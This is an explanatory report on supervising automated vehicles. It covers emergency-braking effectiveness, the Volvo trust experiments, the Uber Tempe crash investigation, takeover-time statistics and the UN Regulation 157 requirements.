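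The main difficulty with pairing a large model and a small one is deciding how old the large model's stored result may safely be. *UniFS* (2026), which deals with robots in general, describes the dilemma. If the large model runs much less often than the small one, the small one acts on outdated information. If the two run at similar rates, most of the time saving is lost. With five updates a second, the stored result can be 200 ms out of date when the next one arrives, on top of the time it took to compute.

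Designs differ in what the slow part passes to the fast part. According to *SWIFT* (2026), DriveVLM-Dual passes a rough path and AsyncDriver passes guidance in language. SWIFT's slow part predicts how the scene will develop, far enough ahead to cover both the gap between updates and the measured delay of each update. Its fast part receives this prediction along with the current camera views.

The fast part needs those current views to respond in time to the pedestrian behind the van. If it only follows the latest path from the slow part, the taxi cannot respond until the large model has processed the new scene. The large model's delay matters little in the emergency if the fast part can detect the pedestrian and brake by itself, and the large model can then handle the slower questions that might otherwise go to a remote assistant.

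It is hard to judge from many published tests whether this works. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* objects that an earlier paired design, DriveVLA-W0, was evaluated only on "open-loop" benchmarks, where the model's output does not control a car and a late answer has no consequences. FlashDrive's accuracy scores, which measure how far a predicted path lies from the true one, show almost no loss from the faster computing, but they also can't show whether the car would have stopped in time.

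### When the machine supervises the driver

Automatic emergency braking reverses the usual arrangement by having a computer supervise a human driver. The person drives an ordinary car while the computer, which reacts faster, monitors the road ahead. If a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked, the computer applies the brakes without needing permission.

The best recent field estimate comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than cars without it. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 55%. The overall reduction grew from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the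 technology.

The researchers compared the crashes that the feature should prevent with control crashes that it should not affect. They did this because cars with the feature might also cover more miles or have more careful drivers, which would distort a simple count of crashes. If, for every 100 control crashes, cars without the feature ran into the vehicle ahead 100 times and cars with it did so 51 times, the estimated reduction would be 49%.

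Every car in the study with automatic braking also had a forward collision warning, so some of the benefit may come from drivers who heard the warning and braked themselves. The data show what the factory installed, not whether the system was on at the time, so the benefit of a working system could be larger than the estimate. Carmakers have a stake in the result and take part in the partnership's decisions, which NHTSA's *PARTS* describes as reached by consensus, but MITRE, an independent non-profit, carried out the analysis.

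The results for pedestrians and cyclists are much weaker. Vehicles with pedestrian braking had 8.5% fewer frontal crashes with them, and the estimated 10% reduction in fatal or serious crashes is too uncertain to count as a reliable effect. This may be partly because the system has far less time to react to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van than to a car that has been in view for several seconds.

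A federal rule issued in May 2024 would require more than most of these systems were built to do. New cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. They would also have to apply the brakes at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

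Carmakers object that such a system would brake when it should not. With the braking rate and 0.35-second delay used above, the system must detect the danger about 2.3 seconds before impact to stop behind a stationary car from 62 mph, compared with 1.3 seconds from 30 mph. A driver 2.3 seconds from a stopped car might be looking at a phone or about to change lanes, and the earlier the system must decide whether to brake, the harder it is to tell which.

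The industry's main trade group sued to block the rule in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision. The agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light, and has asked for data on false braking.

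*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the same government is hurrying to approve automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

Existing automatic braking systems would stay on the market under a later deadline. By the end of 2023, 20 manufacturers were already fitting them to at least 95% of their new US vehicles under a voluntary agreement, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report. But buyers would wait longer for a guarantee that the systems work at motorway speeds and in the dark.

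## Watching from the driver's seat

In vehicles with driver assistance and test vehicles with safety drivers, the person has to step in when the computer fails, the reverse of automatic emergency braking. If the failure is silent, the person has to notice it without an alarm.

### Giving the car a chance

An ordinary driver brakes on seeing a queue of stopped cars ahead. Someone supervising an automated vehicle must first decide whether to brake, because the vehicle usually brakes by itself. They have to notice that it isn't slowing and conclude that it won't before they act.

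Suppose the vehicle approaches the queue at 30 mph and normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s². It normally starts braking 30 metres from the queue, so the watcher can see nothing wrong until it passes that point. Hard braking at 7 m/s² can still stop it from 12.8 metres away. The watcher therefore has 17 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to notice that the vehicle has not braked, decide to intervene and get a foot to the brake pedal. At 65 mph, the watcher has 2.8 seconds.

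A vehicle that normally brakes later leaves the watcher even less time to intervene. If it usually brakes at 5 m/s², the watcher has only 0.4 seconds at 30 mph. A system that brakes early and gently is therefore easier to supervise than one that brakes late and hard, even if both always stop in time when they work.

The person watching could be cautious and brake before the vehicle normally would. But a motorist who did this at every queue would gain little from the automation, and a safety driver who did it would keep the engineers from learning what their software can do.

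Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, describe an earlier experiment that compared two kinds of cruise control. One held a constant speed, and the other also slowed for the car ahead. When the car ahead braked and the second kind failed without warning, drivers using it braked later than drivers using the first kind, who did not expect help. The drivers who braked later probably let the gap close further because they were waiting for the system to respond.

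### Crashing with eyes on the hazard

Volvo's researchers found that some drivers supervising an automated car don't intervene before it hits something. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The best-known result comes from the 76 who took part in two of the experiments.

Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a car that followed another one around a rural test track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). A person in the back seat stood in for a highly reliable automated system. The drivers knew they had to supervise throughout, and their instructions gave examples of hazards the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. If they looked away too long or too often, the car displayed a reminder.

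Then the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary object about three seconds ahead. The object was an inflatable car for some drivers and a garbage bag for others. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. About half of those who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

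Pipkorn and colleagues later reviewed the videos to find out where the delay arose. They compared drivers who said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the situation with drivers who said they had not. Both groups first looked surprised about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, which they had glimpsed earlier as they came over a crest. But the trusting drivers typically began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching it, and the others 1.9 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 16 metres in those 0.8 seconds.

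All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust, and none were among the 26 who reported low trust. This comparison is not conclusive, because the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an object has a good reason to say they expected the car to avoid it. They also knew they were in an experiment, and a garbage bag on an empty test track is not very frightening. But the videos don't depend on what the drivers said afterwards, and they show that many noticed something early and acted late.

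A warning might have ended the wait. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a separate test-track experiment in which the car issued a takeover request before the hazard came into view, and nobody crashed.

The Volvo result is eight years old and doesn't cover the systems on sale today. Newer systems may fail less often, but that gives drivers even more reason to wait before intervening.

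More recent research also examines what people lose when they stop steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a simulator study of day and night driving, notes that drivers normally coordinate their eyes and hands, looking where they are about to steer. In an earlier experiment by Navarro and colleagues, drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead more often than drivers who steered themselves. They were also less stable when they took over to avoid an obstacle, so a person can watch the road carefully and still be badly prepared to steer.

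This doesn't necessarily conflict with Volvo's finding about hands on the wheel. Volvo's drivers had to steer around something that wasn't moving. If the car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel may resist by reflex, as Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

The Volvo drivers had been supervising for only half an hour, with reminders to pay attention. Without them, attention tends to drift.

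In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

A road is more interesting to watch than a blank dial, but a good automated system fails far less often than Mackworth's pointer jumped. If a test car averages 25 mph and makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, its safety driver will wait 400 hours, or ten working weeks, between mistakes.

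Short experiments can measure how people steer once they take over, but not how well they keep watch after two uneventful months. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), for example, used simulated drives of 15 seconds each.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this problem is built into automation. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* dealt mainly with industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Designers automated the work because they considered people unreliable, but then relied on them for a task that people are particularly bad at.

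Bainbridge also saw that taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An operator who intervenes once a year is out of practice and probably faces a harder situation than usual, since the automatic system would otherwise have handled it. Pipkorn applies the same reasoning to cars, where failures are often silent and follow long periods of normal operation.

Better automation can make a supervised car safer even if the watcher misses a larger share of its failures, because the number of crashes depends on both how often the system fails and how often the watcher misses the failure. If failures become ten times rarer while the share that the watcher misses rises from 10% to 50%, the number of crashes still falls by half. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to stop counting on the watcher to catch as large a share of the failures as before.

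### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, with a safety driver at the wheel. The most detailed account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

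The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The road was dry, and streetlights lit her path. For most of the time that remained, the software kept changing its classification of her and its prediction of where she was going.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
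| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
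| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | One-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm sounds, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | | | Safety driver turns the wheel |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. She therefore kept appearing to stand still, although she was walking steadily across the road. When the software kept the same classification long enough to detect her movement, it treated her as travelling along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and in any case it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

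The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking very abruptly, a pause it called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the safety driver time to take control, but the car gave no sound or light to alert the driver that the pause had begun.

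If the danger remained after the pause, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. The car could therefore lose its last chance to avoid a crash during the pause, and then not brake hard because it was too late. In Tempe, it hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car's recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how the pause affected the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would not have avoided her, but could have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. This assumes the braking force could build up quickly, but Uber's software also limited how fast it could increase. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and allowed braking force to build up four times as fast.

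Most of the delay occurred earlier, while the software was tracking the woman but had not detected that she was crossing. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its classification changed. In the simulation, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

### The brakes Uber had switched off

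The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its automated driving system was in control. According to Volvo and Uber, the two sets of radar would have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Warnings would have begun 2.5 seconds before impact and braking 1.4 seconds before. Volvo made the car, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly at a speed close to the upper limit for the system's pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a moving dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or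 hit it at a much lower speed.

Uber solved the technical conflict within nine months of the crash by moving its own radars to a different frequency and adding rules for conflicting brake commands. When testing resumed in December 2018, Volvo's system stayed on.

Uber had replaced a fast automatic backup with a slow human one, so the supervised test car had less protection against this hazard than the ordinary car it was built from.

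### The person who was supposed to brake

Uber told its safety drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. It also expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. A conscientious driver would therefore have had to wait before taking over.

The safety driver in Tempe had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. One look lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before the impact, when even instant full braking could not have stopped the car in time.

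The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or at least made it less severe. It estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding. The stopping-distance formula gives a similar result. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact when it came out of a bend, and full braking on that road would have stopped it in about 22 metres, so a driver could have waited 2.6 seconds before braking and still stopped in time.

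The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. She was clearly at fault, but this ranking puts too much weight on her. The NTSB itself said that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. She had completed the route 73 times with the system in control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Long experience with a car that drives well by itself encourages people to stop watching, which investigators call automation complacency.

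Uber had also made her lapse more likely and harder to catch. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining person had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

Every Uber test car had a camera facing the driver. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and usually did so only after somebody reported a problem. Even with these occasional checks, they identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked videos of the driver in Tempe.

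### How quickly trained drivers respond

One distracted employee doesn't show how well an attentive one can do. Favarò and colleagues studied how quickly safety drivers responded, using reports that California required from companies testing automated vehicles. The reports covered disengagements, cases in which the automated driving system stopped driving or the safety driver took over.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) covers drivers' response times in 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers. The average response time ranged from 0.83 seconds at the fastest manufacturer to 3.10 seconds at the slowest. At 30 mph, a car travels 11 metres in the shorter time and 42 metres in the longer one. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, so most of the takeovers must have come from manufacturers whose drivers responded quickly.

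A response in about a second is fast and within the range that Waymo's model predicts for an attentive motorist. It also supports using safety drivers, because someone who expects trouble and has their hands near the wheel can respond quickly.

But these figures measure only what California asked companies to report, the time between an alert to the driver and the driver taking control. A silent failure triggers no alert, so the driver first has to notice the problem and decide that the car won't correct it. Those steps took the longest in Volvo's experiments. The figures also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

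Takeover times usually have a long upper tail, as Liang and colleagues point out, so some drivers need much longer than the average. Differences between companies may partly reflect how each one measured the time or what kinds of events led to its takeovers.

A quick takeover can also lead to a different crash. In one of Uber's earlier incidents, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The safety driver took control, steered away and hit a parked car. That may well have been better than a head-on collision, but the takeover would count as a success either way if judged only by response time.

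### Helping people to keep watching

Uber changed almost every part of the safety driver's job after Tempe. It put a second person back in the car to record events and help keep watch. It gave new recruits at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before letting them operate a test car, including practice in emergency manoeuvres and in talking to their partner. It also cut the limit on time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four, with a break after two.

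The new cars also had a camera system that checked where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB concluded that these changes began to address the failures it had found, but its investigation did not measure how much each change helped.

It is easy to overestimate how much a second person helps, because both people may miss the same hazards while they are talking to each other or while each assumes that the other is watching. They would both miss only one hazard in a hundred if each missed one in ten independently. The passenger also has to warn the driver, which takes time that an emergency may not allow. A the second person probably helps more by discouraging long distractions, such as half an hour of television, than by warning the driver when a pedestrian appears.

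A camera can detect a driver looking at a phone every time it happens, while a supervisor who reviews occasional videos finds out weeks later. If a camera had alerted the safety driver in Tempe two seconds into her last look down, she would have had about four seconds before impact. But a camera can't detect whether someone understands what they see. Every driver who crashed in Volvo's experiments would have passed a check that only measured where they were looking.

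Checking the steering wheel is less reliable. Many cars with driver assistance have measured small forces on the wheel to judge whether the driver is holding it. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), Tesla drivers complained that their cars told them to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there. One said the system had switched itself off for this reason. These false warnings annoy attentive drivers and lead them to dismiss the message.

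Still, a hands-on requirement can help as part of a wider system. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to hold the wheel. They coped better when the system failed without warning and let the car drift out of its lane.

A more radical solution is to let the person drive and have the computer watch. De Winter and colleagues tested this idea with 91 people in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Some participants supervised automated driving, while others drove themselves with a backup system that tracked their eyes and could take over when they were distracted. The researchers didn't announce when the backup was active, so that drivers would be less likely to rely on it. This resembles automatic emergency braking, except that the computer steps in when the driver stops paying attention rather than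 when a collision is imminent.

### Driver assistance on public roads

Private motorists have none of the training, shift limits or supervisors that a testing company can provide. They also choose when to use driver assistance, often on long motorway journeys where little happens.

The same pattern had appeared in private cars before Tempe. The NTSB named driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. One killed the driver in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and the other happened in Culver City, California, in January 2018. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers were engaged and to alert those who weren't. Most replied with plans to do so.

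In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little.

Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those checks through a software update. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had also crashed. The 211 crashes show that drivers on real roads, like those on Volvo's test track, hit things they had time to avoid. They don't show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less common, since the count includes neither the miles people drove with the system nor the crashes it prevented.

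Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways while a camera monitors their eyes. NHTSA began investigating it in April 2024, after two fatal crashes in which cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night. By January 2025, the investigation covered about 129,000 cars. NHTSA reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or above, to reduce false detections.

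Because of that limit, the driver has to respond without the system's help to one of the hazards that take longest to stop for. At 65 mph, each second spent waiting for the system to brake adds 29 metres to the stopping distance. The car reliably slows down for moving traffic, so experience teaches the driver to wait, and only a driver who knows about the limit has a reason to act immediately.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the company's more advanced supervised feature had driven through red lights and into the wrong lanes. Some of these mistakes are especially hard for a driver to catch. If a car stops correctly at a red light and then pulls away without warning, the driver has perhaps a second to brake before it enters the junction.

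## Being called back to the wheel

Under conditional automation, the person in the driver's seat can read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. But someone who has been reading may not know how fast the car is going, which lane it is in or what is behind it, and has to find out before taking over.

The arrangement also offers almost no protection against a silent failure, because nobody has to be watching when it happens.

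### From the alert to stable control

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone while the car drives itself along a motorway at 120 km/h. The car detects a crash blocking its lane, sounds a chime and displays a message. The driver works out what the chime means, looks up, puts the phone down, takes the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. They also need to check where the crashed vehicles are, whether the next lane is free and whether anyone is approaching fast from behind. Then they decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. Getting past the crash and settling into the new lane takes several more seconds.

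These steps overlap. A driver can grab the wheel long before understanding the scene, and can even start steering before understanding it.

Takeover time runs from the request to the first deliberate steering or braking. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate if it turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or moves the brake pedal more than 10%. This includes the time spent looking up and getting hands and feet into place. It leaves out everything after the first input and doesn't measure how much the driver had understood by then. A driver who swerves without looking after 1.5 seconds therefore scores better than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly after three.

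It is less clear which step takes longest. Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles cites two experiments in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready barely changed from one situation to another. Other experiments have found that moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and processing the alert. Both findings can be right, because the movement may take a long but fairly constant time, while the time needed to understand the scene depends on the traffic.

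### How long drivers take

The most widely used figures come from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels 91 metres in that time.

That average summarises 520 results, each itself the average for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. Liang and colleagues mistakenly describe them as 520 takeovers. Averaging within each group hides how slow the slowest drivers were.

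Even the group averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, drivers who had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds. Drivers with plenty of time check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. The 2.72 seconds therefore depends on how much time the experimenters allowed as well as how fast people can respond.

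Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. The table shows how much each condition changed the average takeover time.

| Condition | Change in takeover time | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
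| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Looking at something hands-free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

What drivers hold matters more than what they look at. The researchers conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a screen mounted in the car may be safer.

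Drivers need longer to take back control in traffic because they have to check it before they act. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Older drivers took 2.41 and 3.41 seconds. A phone conversation usually added a few tenths of a second or less.

Age has no consistent effect. Körber's older drivers were about as fast as the younger ones, but in another experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Older people may compensate for slower reactions by taking over as soon as they can, even when they don't have to, or by getting less absorbed in other activities.

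Most of the experiments tested the same people under several conditions, and drivers respond about a second faster the second time. The results may therefore underestimate how long an owner takes to respond if they have to take over only twice a year, since that owner is more like a first-time participant. Also, only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and people in a simulator know that they can't get hurt.

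The safety drivers in California's reports responded in less than half the average time measured in these experiments. But they were already watching the road, so their times show little about how quickly someone who has been reading would respond.

### The slow end of the distribution

A car that allowed 2.72 seconds for a takeover would not give many drivers enough time. Takeover times are skewed to the right because nobody can respond in much less than half a second, but there is no similar limit on how slowly they can respond. The few very slow drivers pull the mean above the median, the time within which half the drivers respond.

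A worked example shows how many drivers might miss a given time budget. It assumes that individual takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form the familiar bell curve. Two numbers then fix its shape:

- the mean, here 2.72 seconds
- the ratio of the mean to the median, here 1.123, which Zhang and colleagues calculated from 14 experiments that reported both

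The median is 2.72 / 1.123 = 2.42 seconds. In a log-normal distribution, the spread of the logarithms is σ = √(2 ln 1.123) = 0.48. The share of drivers who take longer than a time budget T is

share = 1 − Φ(ln(T / 2.42) / 0.48)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

The middle column of the table shows how many drivers have made no input by the end of the budget. In the last column, drivers must start two seconds earlier, on the assumption that they need that long to get past the obstacle.

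| Time budget | No input in time | Too late to finish a two-second manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6.6% | 33% |
| 7 s | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| 10 s | 0.16% | 0.7% |

About 40% of drivers take longer than the mean. An estimated one in 70 takes more than seven seconds, and one in 600 takes more than ten. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would put only about one in 1,000 beyond seven seconds and fewer than one in ten million beyond ten. An engineer who knew only the mean and standard deviation and assumed a bell curve would conclude that a ten-second budget was enough for practically every driver.

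The result also depends on what drivers were doing. In conditions where they held a device, the average takeover time was 3.61 seconds. With that mean and the same ratio of mean to median, 5% of drivers would fail to take over within a seven-second time budget.

These shares illustrate the problem and don't predict what would happen on the road. The log-normal curve fits the 520 group averages better than a bell curve does, but individual drivers may follow a different one. The true tail of slow responses is probably heavier, because averages usually leave out participants who never responded. A curve fitted to alert volunteers also can't account for a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe.

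### Too little time and too much

Drivers respond faster when they have less time to take over, but not more safely. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers travelling at 120 km/h first steered or braked after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds to take over, and after 2.89 seconds when they had seven.

With the five-second budget, the obstacle was 167 metres away at the request and 97 metres away when the average driver responded. Stopping from there requires braking at 5.7 m/s². The average driver with seven seconds took longer to respond but still had 137 metres left, and so needed only 4.1 m/s². The five-second group also had less time to look around, which matters more if they decide to change lanes.

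A low average takeover time is a poor design target because fast responses can be hazardous. Zhang and colleagues note that in several experiments, drivers who had little time took over quickly but braked or steered severely. They recommend giving drivers more time, using sensors that detect problems further ahead or data sent by other vehicles.

Beyond a certain point, giving drivers more time stops helping. A driver who gets a request to take over long before anything looks wrong may think it is a false alarm or go back to their phone. In one experiment with two-stage warnings, drivers preferred a seven-second gap between the warnings, and a nine-second gap led them to pay more attention to their other task.

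Based on findings like these, Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U: as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, outcomes improve, peak and then decline gently. The improvement has strong support, but the decline is more speculative, since the review offers the curve as a hypothesis to test, and "outcomes" includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety. In one experiment, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, which is evidence against the decline. An overlong budget may annoy drivers or let their attention drift without causing more crashes.

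Researchers have not agreed on where the peak lies. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds across the experiments in the review, partly because the experiments tested different speeds and used different measures of success. In one experiment, seven seconds was suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

### Fitting the time to the driver

An adaptive time budget would give each driver roughly the time they need. The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic and from what its cameras and other sensors show about the driver's eyes, hands and feet. It would then add a buffer for the manoeuvre and ask the driver to take over when the total equals the time left.

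Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the time budgets that earlier experiments had recommended. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, which left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 312 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds.

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) put 57 people in a driving simulator to find a suitable buffer. Each took over driving nine times at 100 km/h, with a crash seven seconds ahead in their lane. Beforehand, they did a memory task at one of three levels of difficulty. Everyone avoided the crash every time. Denser traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply and come closer to crashing. A harder memory task also brought them closer to crashing, but had no clear effect on braking or steering.

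Every driver had seven seconds to take over, so those with five to six seconds left after their first input were the ones who had responded within two seconds. Their takeovers went best. They braked and steered more gently and felt less at risk. But they may have been more skilled or faced an emptier road, so the experiment doesn't show that a longer buffer after the first input would make a slow driver's takeover equally smooth. It also can't show that a much longer buffer does harm, because nobody had one.

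The researchers also asked drivers how much time they would have liked, and used the answers to set a rule. If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds. Otherwise it adds 5.30. Near the threshold, this can give less time to a driver who is predicted to be slower. A driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds in total, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A real system would need a smoother rule to avoid this.

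The adaptive rule came closer to drivers' preferences than the fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. The gain is modest, especially since drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds. A fixed budget of nine seconds might have achieved much of the same improvement and would have been a fairer comparison. None of the participants drove with an adaptive budget.

An adaptive system also can't give the driver more time than the situation allows. If the automated system has to stop working at the end of a mapped section of road, the car can predict this minutes ahead and choose when to call the driver. But if a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, the driver has only the time it takes the car to get there. Liang and colleagues accept that their method is not meant for such cases, in which the car must act itself.

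The car can give the driver more time to take over by slowing down. At 130 km/h, it reaches an obstacle 250 metres away in 6.9 seconds. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² as soon as it asks the driver to take over, it gets there in 9.3 seconds, at about half the speed. This helps a driver who is slow to respond more than a more urgent chime would, although braking without an obvious reason can surprise the traffic behind.

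### What the car must do while it waits

The main international rule for this kind of system is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers cars that keep themselves in lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited the system to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, the limit has been 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can also change lanes by itself when the driver fails to respond.

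The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car may issue one for a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. As soon as the demand begins, the car must switch off anything the driver has been watching on its displays, but it can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand.

The car must wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to respond before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally ends in a stop. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. In 10 seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

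The car must continue to drive safely over that distance. If preventing an imminent collision requires braking harder than 5 m/s², the threshold in the United Nations rule, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates. If it meets a hazard too sudden to avoid, it may not switch itself off and leave the driver to deal with it.

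For a slower car that cuts in ahead, the regulation gives a formula. As long as the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

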